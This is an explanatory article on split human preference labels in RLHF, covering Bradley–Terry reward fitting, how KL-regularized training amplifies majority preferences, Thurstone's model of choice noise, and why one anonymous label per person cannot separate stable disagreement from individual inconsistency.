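# Annotator disagreement and individual choice noise in split preference labels

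## What a 60–40 split is and what training does with it

A preference label records which of two AI responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Chatbot developers collect many such labels and use them to train language models, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When several people label the same pair, they often choose differently, and their labels are then called split. The running example is a pair of responses, A and B, for which 60% of the labels favour A and 40% favour B.

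A 60–40 split can come from stable disagreement, where people differ in lasting ways over which response is better, or from choice noise, where the same person answers the same comparison differently on different occasions. Standard training treats the two alike, although they call for different corrections.

### Collecting the labels

An annotator, often a paid contractor, reads a prompt and two responses written by language models, and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". Another, which the annotator preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source.

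Some projects also ask annotators how strong their preference is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and asked annotators to justify their choice in a sentence or two. Training often discards the grades. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an early project that used an eight-point scale but reduced each rating to a choice between the two responses before training.

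The number of people who label each pair varies a lot. Wang and colleagues required three to five. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset in which only a small subset of comparisons have several annotators. Most have just one, so they cannot show a split. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released 233,319 comparisons from five countries, with at least ten annotators on each of more than 2,500 sets of responses.

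### From labels to a reward

Developers next fit a reward model, a model that gives each response a single score. They usually start from an existing language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to the labels. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, the formula gives the chance that A wins the comparison as

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

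Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and the chance rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For the 60–40 pair, write d for the difference r_A − r_B. The average loss per label is then

L(d) = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference d is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6. Solving for d gives ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. The loss depends only on this difference, so scores of 0.405 and 0 fit the labels exactly as well as scores of 3.405 and 3.

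This answer assumes one pair with plenty of labels and freely adjustable scores. A real reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so labels on other pairs also affect the result. Developers may also change the labels before fitting the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects replace the individual labels with the majority vote. That turns 60–40 into 100–0, which no finite score difference fits best, because a larger difference always fits slightly better.

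Keeping every label does not fully solve the problem either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained some reward models on majority votes and others on all the individual labels. Both kinds separated the two responses about as sharply when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. A particular reward model may therefore give a 60–40 pair a reward difference noticeably different from the 0.405 that the formula implies.

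### From the reward to a trained model

In the last stage, the language model learns to produce responses that score well. Reward alone is a dangerous target, because the reward model is imperfect and a language model can drift into repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score highly. Most RLHF systems, Lambert notes, therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Training then aims for the highest value of

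average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a small β lets it chase reward. (Notation varies between papers, and the β of Halpern and colleagues is the reciprocal of this one.)

With only two responses available, the best solution takes a few lines. Let q be the chance that the trained model produces A, and q₀ the chance that the starting model does. The quantity to maximise is

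q r_A + (1 − q) r_B − β [ q log(q/q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)) ].

Setting its slope in q to zero gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + d/β.

So training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(d/β). If the starting model produces A and B equally often, those odds are 1. Putting in d = log(0.6/0.4) then leaves

q/(1 − q) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

| KL coefficient β | Odds of A against B | How often the trained model produces A |
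|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69.2% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |

The trained model reproduces the split at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it produces B only about once in sixty attempts. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result and puts the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, the end of the table where training exaggerates the split most. In the paper's example, an 80–20 split at β = 0.1 becomes 99.9999% for the majority response. The same formula applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model.

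The result also depends on the starting model. If it produced A only 10% of the time, the 60–40 labels at β = 0.1 would raise A to about 86.5% rather than 98.3%. The formula describes the ideal end point, which an actual training run only approximates.

The people behind the labels enter this calculation through one number, 0.6. Nothing in it depends on why the labels split.

### Two readings of the same split

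Suppose that 100 annotators each compare A and B. In one case, 60 of them always choose A and the other 40 always choose B. In the other, each of the 100 chooses A six times in ten.

The personal choice probability, p_i, is the chance that person i picks A when shown the pair. In the version with two camps, p_i is 1 for 60 people and 0 for 40. In the version where everyone leans slightly to A, p_i is 0.6 for all of them. The observed split estimates the average p_i, which is 0.6 in both versions. (The wavering annotators might give 57 or 64 votes for A, but the expected number is 60.) Real groups can also mix the two, with some people firm and others wavering.

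Prompts that fit each version are easy to think of. Zhang, Milli and colleagues imagine a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, and neither group is likely to change its mind by the next day. Slocum and colleagues mention a choice between two synonyms in a sentence, where a person may have no strong preference. Someone asked twice might well give different answers.

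The Bradley–Terry formula fits both explanations of a 60–40 split. Lambert introduces it as a model of a judge whose choices noisily reflect the responses' underlying strengths, similar to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's earlier model of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues define the formula's probability as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. The probability is 0.6 whether the randomness comes from a single judge's choices or from which annotator is drawn. Halpern and colleagues observe that, in practice, the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

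How well the trained model serves people depends on what produced the split. If all 100 people lean towards A, a model that produces A 98.3% of the time nearly always gives them the response they lean towards, but if 40 of them firmly prefer B, it nearly always gives those 40 the response they would have rejected. Slocum and colleagues see concentrating on the majority response mainly as a failure to represent a population's views. They also acknowledge that it can help when the variation is random error, because it then filters out the error as a majority vote would.

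Developers have three broad corrections to choose from:

- Collapse to the mean gives everyone the response with the highest estimated average utility, the average over people of how good a response is for each of them.
- Matching produces each response as often as people prefer it, so that A appears six times in ten, which is what Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, can be set to do.
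- Personalization gives each person the response that a model predicts that person will prefer.

### How often annotators disagree

Split labels are common. Published agreement rates show roughly how common, but not whether the splits come from disagreement between annotators or from noise in each person's choices. If a large population's labels on one pair divide 60–40, two people drawn from it at random will agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, counting the cases where both choose A and those where both choose B. That figure is the same whether the population consists of two groups with firm, opposing preferences or of people who all waver.

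Agreement depends heavily on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement between people who compared 300 pairs of chatbot responses and could answer "tie", compared with a usual range of 60–75%. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations. They spent over an hour on the average comparison and still agreed only 71% of the time. The labels in *GDPval* and *STATe-of-Thoughts* were used to evaluate AI systems, not to train them.

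Another way to measure disagreement is to count the pairs that divide people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this using the individual annotations behind two training datasets. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and 24% of those in *HelpSteer2* (2024), which had three to five. The researchers attribute most of this disagreement to people's tastes rather than to mistakes, but their counts alone cannot establish that, because an annotator who wavers also produces diverging labels.

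Some datasets show far higher agreement because their makers removed disagreement before measuring it. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three lay more than two points apart. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.890. For the unfiltered labels in MultiPref and *HelpSteer2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found 0.268 and 0.389. The datasets differ in other ways too, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. But the 0.890 covers only the labels left after filtering, which removes firmly held minority views as readily as careless answers.

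Agreement figures from before 2025 are dated, though people still cite them. *HelpSteer2* reported that weighted kappa for its helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, with about half of all annotations eventually excluded. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, annotators who produced the training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group who produced none of them.

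*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, about 63%, but this is the agreement between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the crowdworkers they had hired. Slocum and colleagues cite the remaining 37% as disagreement across raters and add that much of it is thought to be random noise. Because the original figure compares two different groups, it doesn't directly measure how much crowdworkers disagree among themselves, let alone how inconsistent any one of them is.

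The oldest of these studies, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), found that annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time about which summary of a text was better. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some may have noticed errors they had missed, which would suggest that the earlier disagreement was noise, or some may have persuaded others to give up a real preference.

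## Choice noise within one person

Suppose one annotator compares responses A and B many times and picks A in 60% of the comparisons. The labels split 60–40 even though they all come from one person. The standard model of this wavering is almost a century old.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people who compare the same pair repeatedly do not always give the same answer. The examples were weights, shades of grey, handwriting samples and children's drawings, but the law covers any quality that one thing can have more of than another. For two AI responses it works like this:

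1. Each time a person reads response A, they form an impression of how good it is. The impression varies between readings around an average, u_A, with a standard deviation of σ_A.
2. Impressions of response B vary in the same way, with average u_B and standard deviation σ_B.
3. The person perceives a gap between the two impressions. Its average is the person's utility gap, u_A − u_B, but on a given occasion it may be larger, smaller or even negative.
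4. The person picks A if the perceived gap is positive and B if it is negative.

The standard deviation of the perceived gap is the noise spread,

s = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B),

where r is the correlation between the errors in the two impressions. Thurstone described two influences on r. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, which makes r positive, and the shared error cancels out of the comparison. Contrast has the opposite effect, because an unusually fine specimen makes the one next to it look worse.

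If the perceived gap follows a normal distribution, the chance that it is positive is

P(A) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / s),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Two equally good responses give 50%, and the chance of picking A rises towards 100% as the gap grows relative to the noise.

The normal distribution is partly a matter of definition, because Thurstone spaced the scale so that one person's impressions of a specimen would follow a normal curve. The definition is still testable, since a scale that gives a normal curve for one specimen should also give one for others of similar quality.

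### From the general law to Case V

The general law cannot be used directly because it always has more unknowns than equations. Each pair adds one observed choice rate but also its own unknown correlation r. Thurstone therefore introduced assumptions in stages and numbered the results Case I to Case V.

| Case | Who judges | Assumption added | Noise spread s |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person, many times | r is the same for every pair | √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) |
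| II | Many people, once each | Impressions are normal across the group | As in Case I |
| III | Either | r = 0 | √(σ_A² + σ_B²) |
| IV | Either | σ_A and σ_B differ little | About 0.707(σ_A + σ_B) |
| V | Either | σ_A = σ_B = σ | 1.414σ |

Case I needs at least five specimens, which give ten pairs to solve for nine unknowns. Case V is far simpler because each choice rate converts directly into a gap between two specimens. Thurstone considered Case V suitable for rough measurement and warned against assuming equal spreads without testing that assumption.

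Case V's assumption of equal spreads is doubtful for AI responses. An annotator's impression of a two-line answer may hardly change between readings, while the impression of a long technical answer may depend on which parts the annotator reads closely. In an example from Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, impressions of specimen B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B equally often, so Case V would treat the two gaps as equal, but the gap between C and B is 50% larger than the gap between B and A.

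### One judge many times, or many judges once

Case I and Case II apply the same equation to different data. Case I covers one observer who judges every pair repeatedly, and Case II covers a group whose members each judge every pair once. Thurstone separated them because the normal curve holds by definition for a single observer but is an assumption for a group. He considered the assumption safe if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a specimen. Thurstone's *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* draws the distinction less carefully, treating repeated showings of a pair to one subject and a single showing to each member of a group as two ways to get the same proportion.

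Preference datasets are almost always Case II data, because the labels on a given pair usually come from different people. A noise spread estimated from these labels therefore includes the differences between people as well as each person's wavering. Thurstone excluded groups like the two firm camps described earlier. The formula still produces a small average gap for them, although nobody in either camp is close to indifferent.

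The calculations that follow therefore apply when 60% is one person's own choice rate.

### What a 60% choice rate implies

Setting Φ(gap/s) to 0.6 and solving gives

utility gap = Φ⁻¹(0.6) × s ≈ 0.253 s.

The person likes A slightly better, but the gap is only about a quarter of the noise spread. The person is close to indifferent in the sense that the random error in the perceived gap is larger than the gap itself four times out of five.

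The choice rate determines only the ratio of gap to noise. A gap of 0.253 with a noise spread of 1 gives a choice rate of 60%, and so does a gap of 2.53 with a noise spread of 10. A tired annotator can waver over a difference they would see clearly when rested.

Many later models replace the normal curve with the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry formula, using λ × the utility gap in place of the score difference. The choice precision λ measures how strongly a person's choices depend on the utility gap. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, describes both the normal and logistic versions for choices between gambles and notes that the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to 1/λ.

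In the logistic version, a 60% choice rate means that λ × gap is about 0.405, the same as the reward difference for a 60–40 pair. This is larger than 0.253 only because the units differ. Logistic noise has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.814, in units of 1/λ, so the gap is 0.405/1.814, or about 0.224 s.

| How often the person picks A | Gap with normal noise | Gap with logistic noise |
|---|---|---|
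| 60% | 0.253 s | 0.224 s |
| 75% | 0.674 s | 0.606 s |
| 90% | 1.282 s | 1.211 s |
| 99% | 2.326 s | 2.533 s |
| 99.9% | 3.090 s | 3.808 s |

The choice between the normal and logistic curves hardly matters for a pair near 60–40, but it matters more when one response is much better. At a gap of 3 s, a person picks the worse response 0.13% of the time with normal noise and 0.43% of the time with logistic noise. A few labels favoring a much worse response are therefore easier to reconcile with the logistic curve.

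### Indifference, slips and deliberate variation

Thurstone's law describes inconsistency that comes from near-indifference, so errors become rarer as the gap between the two options widens. People can also answer inconsistently for reasons that have little to do with that gap.

They may slip, by clicking the wrong button or mixing up which response was on the left. The simplest model gives each choice the same chance ε of coming out reversed, however large the gap. Adding slips to Thurstone's formula gives

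P(A) = (1 − ε) Φ(gap/s) + ε (1 − Φ(gap/s)).

Slips alone would produce a 60–40 split only if they reversed 40% of a person's answers, which is implausible for anyone paying attention. Lower slip rates change the estimate only a little. If slips reverse 10% of answers, an observed 60% corresponds to an intended 62.5%, and the gap rises from 0.253 s to 0.319 s. Slips are easiest to detect on pairs with an obvious winner, where near-indifference causes almost no inconsistency but a person who slips 10% of the time still picks the worse response about 10% of the time.

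People may also vary their answers on purpose, choosing each option some of the time as a hedge because they see merit in both. Their choice rate then reflects the mixture they want, and Thurstone's formula would turn it into a gap with no clear meaning.

### Experiments that repeat the same choice

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from choices between gambles for real money. People may be inconsistent at different rates when they compare chatbot responses, but these experiments can separate the causes of inconsistency better than ordinary labels can.

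Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered small bets to ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen for *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). Moscati describes the procedure in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Participants saw a poker-dice hand and a prize of between 2.5 cents and $5.07. If they accepted the bet, they won the prize by rolling a better hand and otherwise lost 5 cents. Following Thurstone, the experimenters counted a person as indifferent to a bet that the person accepted half the time. They used these points to draw a utility curve for money for each participant except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic to fit any curve.

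Wilcox points to later experiments in which people often switched choices between trials only minutes apart, with no relevant change in between. Changed circumstances, such as differences in finances or mood from week to week, might therefore explain some switching but not all of it.

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave 80 people the same 100 choices between gambles twice, several days apart. The second round put the questions in a new order and swapped the left and right options. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, used the data to compare two models of error. One assumes that a person slips at a constant rate, and the other that noise matters most when two gambles are close in value. They fitted each model separately to each person's answers, combining it with nine theories of how people value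 gambles.

The constant-rate model of slips fitted better overall, but each model was clearly the better fit for many people. Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one error model for everybody would be seriously misleading. The results also depended on the theory of value, because the constant-rate model counts any choice the theory predicts wrongly as a slip, even if the person meant it. The model may therefore have fitted well partly because the theories were imperfect.

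### Testing whether people vary their answers on purpose

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked participants the same questions repeatedly. In the first part, the repeats were far apart and unannounced. In a later part, participants answered the same question three times in a row and knew in advance that they would. Anyone who varied their answers in the later part is very unlikely to have forgotten the question or failed to recognise it.

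The participants were 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles. When the same question was repeated at distant points, 90% gave different answers to at least one question, and 71% still did when the repeats were announced and came in a row. Participants could not collect several prizes by alternating answers, because the experimenters paid for only one randomly drawn round. When asked afterwards why they had varied their answers in the announced repeats, 41 of 52 people (79%) described doing it on purpose, according to two independent coders. One participant wrote that some options "were not clearly better, would give each a try."

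Agranov and Ortoleva also sometimes offered a third option, a computerised coin flip that chose between the two gambles for a fee of one token, worth 5 cents. At least once, 29% of participants paid for it. Shorter experiments gave similar results when three announced repeats were the only task:

- 13 of 26 students varied their answers when the stakes were ten times higher.
- 16 of 47 did so when choosing between payments at different dates.
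- 24 of 57 did so when dividing money between themselves and two other people.

Almost all the inconsistency in the main experiment came from four questions designed to have no obvious winner. On each of these, between 39% and 51% of people were inconsistent across distant repeats, compared with at most 6% on each of the other questions. Agranov and Ortoleva argued that Thurstone's law does not explain this pattern, despite the resemblance, because differences in expected utility explained little once they had accounted for whether a question was hard.

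Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, found a flaw in that argument. The two gambles' average payoffs differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by 15 to 60 in the easy ones. The label "hard" therefore mostly indicated a small gap, and including it in the analysis hid the gap's effect.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of gambles, each four times and never twice in a row. The set included seven of the original pairs and 30 new ones, mostly of the intermediate difficulty that the original pairs lacked. They estimated each person's utilities from 20 other pairs, so that separate choices were used to measure the utility gap and to test its effect. On average, people were inconsistent on 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new pairs and 1.5% of the easy pairs. Inconsistency rose as the estimated gap shrank,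 as Thurstone's law implies.

Almost all the students (97%) were inconsistent on at least one pair, but in 81% of cases a person gave the same answer to a pair all four times. This is a reason to be careful with figures such as Agranov and Ortoleva's 90%. The share of people who ever change an answer grows with the number of questions, and it can be very high even when most answers are stable.

The Zurich experiment also tested whether people's inconsistent answers were attempts to produce a mixture they wanted. In a second part, the students could choose either gamble outright or a 25–75, 50–50 or 75–25 mixture of the two. They chose a mixture 945 times, but only 15% of those mixtures matched how often the same person had chosen each gamble across the four repeats. Some mismatch is inevitable with so few repeats, but a person who picked at random with exactly the chosen odds each time would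 still match about 40% of the time.

People do sometimes vary their choices deliberately, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept the announced repeats as convincing evidence of this. How often people do so depends heavily on how researchers offer the option. In another of the team's experiments, 225 people recruited online were offered a free coin flip between two gambles and chose it only about 5% of the time. *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) found that most people randomized in most questions when they could do so in each row of a list of choices. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people twenty simultaneous copies of the same choice, and a sizable fraction varied their answers even when one option was plainly better, so near-indifference cannot explain their behaviour.

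Ordinary annotation is more like the distant, unannounced repeats than these designs, because annotators usually see a pair once and have no series of answers to balance. Near-indifference is therefore the best-supported explanation for most wavering over a close pair. Slips also add some inconsistency on every pair. An annotator who sees the same pair several times in a row may behave quite differently.

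### Nearly equal responses and missed errors

A person can choose B 40% of the time without being close to indifferent in any sense that matters for training. Suppose that response B contains a factual error. On one reading in five, the annotator notices it and picks A. On the other four readings the two responses seem equally good, and the annotator picks A half the time. The overall chance of picking A is

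0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Thurstone's formula would again give a gap of 0.253 s, the same as for a person choosing between two almost interchangeable wordings. But an annotator who knew about the error might prefer A overwhelmingly. The law measures how the options seemed to the person at the time. *Three Psychophysical Laws*, another of Thurstone's papers, makes clear that the proportions in the law are not proportions of correct judgments. If the person missed a mistake in one option, that option's value to them may be quite different from how it seemed.

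When two responses are nearly equal, showing a person B instead of A does them little harm, and a developer could reasonably spend the annotation budget on other pairs. If some annotators chose B because they missed an error in it, a user who receives B gets a wrong answer. Giving annotators more time or a reliable reference would then raise the share choosing A, while a choice between two good synonyms would probably stay near 60–40.

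Missed errors can also lead most annotators to choose the wrong response. Suppose B is better written, so annotators who overlook its error choose it 70% of the time. If they notice the error on one reading in five, they pick A with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%, and most labels favour B despite its error. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make that majority more certain.

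## Stable disagreement, and why one label per person cannot reveal it

Thurstone's formula can explain a 60–40 split as one person choosing inconsistently. When many people provide the labels, lasting differences between them also contribute to the split, so the model needs a second source of variation.

### Adding differences between people

Let g_i be person i's utility gap, which is negative if they prefer B. Suppose that the gaps follow a normal distribution across the population, with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the population spread. As before, each person perceives their own gap with a noise spread of s, so their personal choice probability is

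p_i = Φ(g_i / s).

Now draw one person at random and collect one label. The gap that this person perceives is the sum of g_i, which has variance τ², and an independent error with variance s². The sum is also normal, with mean μ and variance τ² + s², so

P(A) = Φ(μ / √(τ² + s²)).

The labels split 60–40 whenever μ is 0.253 times the combined spread √(τ² + s²). Very different populations meet that condition.

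| Population | τ | s | μ | People who prefer A | Personal choice probabilities | Labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0 | 1 | 0.253 | 100% | 0.6 for everyone | 60% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.358 | 64% | 0.38 to 0.85 for the middle half of people | 60% |
| Disagreement only | 1 | 0 | 0.253 | 60% | 1 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 60% |

A developer who gives everyone A would disappoint nobody in the first population, 36% of the second and 40% of the third. The second population is the most varied. About 18% of its members would pick A at least nine times in ten, and 5% would pick B that often. Most of the others would vary noticeably in their choices.

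The normal distribution is an assumption. Two groups with firm preferences, whose gaps cluster around two values, would not follow it but would produce the same labels as the disagreement-only population, because without noise each person's label depends only on the sign of their gap. The 40% who choose B might find A almost as good or might strongly dislike it.

Only the ratios among μ, τ and s affect the share, as with one person's choice rate, so we can set one of them to 1 without loss of generality. That leaves two unknowns and only one observed share to estimate them from.

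### Why more annotators do not help

If each annotator answers only once, increasing the number of annotators from ten to a thousand will not show whether there are two camps. The probability that a randomly drawn person chooses A is the average of the personal choice probabilities, which is 0.6 in all three populations. Labels from different people are independent, so the number of votes for A among n people follows the same binomial distribution in each population. Repeating the survey with new people would not reveal a difference either.

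The variance of a single label shows where the information goes. Count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0. Then

Var(label) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i.

The first term comes from inconsistency in each person's choices and the second from differences between people. The two terms are 0.24 and 0 in the noise-only population, about 0.161 and 0.079 in the mixed one, and 0 and 0.24 in the disagreement-only one. They add up to 0.24 in all three, and one label per person reveals only this total. A larger sample narrows the margin of error around 60%, from about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people to 0.3 with 100,000, but it doesn't show how much of the total comes from each term.

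In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved a general version of this result. If two populations have the same average choice probability, any test that tries to tell them apart using one anonymous label per person will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them.

Their model includes another source of split labels, an interface that forces people to choose. Suppose that 20% of annotators firmly prefer A and the other 80% would have answered "no preference" if they could. If those 80% choose at random, half pick A, and A again gets 60% of the labels. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions on which the right response to a split was to average out noise, personalize, or ask for more information. Even with 512 one-off labels per question, a rule that used only those labels picked the right response about as often as random guessing would.

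The argument no longer holds once a dataset links several answers to the same person, but standard reward-model training ignores such links.

### Two meanings of random utility

Economists have long faced the same ambiguity in studies of how people choose between products or ways to travel. *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020) sets out the usual starting point, the random utility theory of the economist Daniel McFadden. The utility of option j for person n is

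u_nj = V_nj + ε_nj,

where V_nj depends on things the researcher has recorded, such as price or travel time, and ε_nj covers everything else.

In Thurstone's work the random part was a fluctuation in one person's impressions. In economics it can also stand for lasting differences between people that the researcher has not observed. Charles Manski's 1977 account of the theory attributed the randomness to the researcher's incomplete information, which allows every individual to be perfectly consistent. Suppose 60% of commuters with the same income and journey time take the train on any given day. Each commuter might take it three days in five, or 60% might live near a station and take it every day. A one-day survey would give the same result in both cases.

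Economists often represent differences in taste with a mixed logit model, in which the importance of price, time or another feature varies from person to person. The predicted choice rate is an average of ordinary logistic choice rates over the distribution of tastes. *MixDPO* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, cites a result by McFadden and Kenneth Train that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. This flexibility helps with prediction, but it also makes a good fit weak evidence that the estimated differences in taste are real.

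Differences in taste are also hard to separate from differences in noise. A choice rate depends only on the product of choice precision and the utility gap, so a rate near 50% can mean a small gap or noisy choices. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned in 1993 that this can mislead comparisons between groups, since one group's preferences may look weaker only because its choices are noisier.

Suppose that specialists choose A 75% of the time and crowdworkers choose it 60% of the time. Assume that the specialists all have the same gap, 0.674, and a noise spread of 1. At least three explanations fit the crowdworkers:

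- They see less difference between the responses, with a gap of 0.253 and the same noise as the specialists.
- They have the same gap as the specialists but a noise spread of about 2.7, perhaps because they read faster.
- They have the same average gap and are individually as consistent as the specialists, but differ among themselves with a population spread of about 2.5.

Only the third involves stable disagreement among the crowdworkers. If it is correct, about 39% of them actually prefer B, although the average crowdworker likes A as much as the specialists do.

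### The variance of reward differences

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the standard kinds of estimator cannot extract the differences between people from a developer's whole dataset, even though it has labels on many thousands of pairs.

The researchers divide people into types. For type u, let Δ_u be the reward of A minus the reward of B. People of that type choose A with probability σ(Δ_u), and the share of labels for A is the average of σ(Δ_u) over the population. They wanted to estimate the variance of Δ_u across people so they could correct direct preference optimization, which in effect ignores that variance.

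Proposition 5.2 states that no M-estimator can estimate this variance consistently from anonymous labels. An M-estimator is any method that assigns a penalty to each data point and picks the answer with the lowest total penalty. Maximum likelihood and least squares both belong to this class. A consistent estimator is one that settles on the true value as the data grow. The proof works like this:

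1. Pick a candidate value for the variance. Let a be its penalty when a label favours A, and b its penalty when a label favours B.
2. A person of type u adds an average penalty of σ(Δ_u) a + (1 − σ(Δ_u)) b.
3. The penalties a and b cannot depend on the person's type, because the data do not record it. Averaging over people therefore replaces σ(Δ_u) with the overall share of labels for A. For the 60–40 pair, the result is 0.6a + 0.4b.
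4. Two populations with the same shares give every candidate the same average penalty. The estimator settles on the same answer for both, even if their true variances differ.

In one such population, everyone has a reward difference of 0.405 and chooses A 60% of the time. In another, half the people have a reward difference of 2.197 and choose A 90% of the time, and half have a reward difference of −0.847 and choose it 30% of the time, which also averages to 60%. The variance is 0 in the first population and about 2.32 in the second, so no single estimate of it can be right for both. The average reward difference also differs, at 0.405 in the first and 0.675 in the second, so anonymous labels are not enough to recover average utility reliably either.

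Shirali and colleagues construct an estimator that works when the data include two labels from each person. They also leave open whether stronger assumptions could reveal types of annotator in anonymous data.

### Looking for types across many responses

One such assumption is that the population consists of a few types, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. Under this assumption, called a mixture model, anonymous labels can provide some information if they cover many pairs drawn from the same set of responses.

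Suppose A is a long answer, B a medium one and C a short one. If everyone shares one set of Bradley–Terry scores, the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or about 69%. Now suppose that 60% of people always prefer the longer answer and 40% always prefer the shorter one. All three pairs then split 60–40, which no single set of scores can reproduce.

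With enough responses, such patterns can determine the types fully. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two Bradley–Terry types and at least five responses. The exact choice rates for all pairs then determine both sets of scores and the size of each type, except in a set of cases so small that a randomly chosen population would almost never fall in it. A count of the unknowns suggests why five responses are enough. They give ten choice rates for nine unknowns, which are four free scores for each type, since only differences between scores matter, and the relative size of the types. Four responses would give only six choice rates for seven unknowns.

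Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, describe one of the exceptions, in which half the people value certain features of a response and the other half dislike them equally strongly. Every pair then splits 50–50, as if everyone were guessing, no matter how strong these preferences are or how many pairs there are.

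Identifying more types requires more information. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to model people who rank a whole set of responses instead of comparing two. Even complete rankings of three responses cannot always distinguish one two-type population from another. In synthetic experiments for *MoPLEx* (2026), a small language model trained on pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing at identifying three or four types, but it succeeded when trained on longer rankings.

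Preference datasets rarely come close to meeting the conditions of the two-type proof. They contain a handful of labels per pair rather than exact choice rates, and most prompts have only a few responses. A new prompt with two responses adds one choice rate but two unknown score differences, one for each type. Adding such prompts helps only if a model assumes that people's tastes carry over from one prompt to the next in a particular way.

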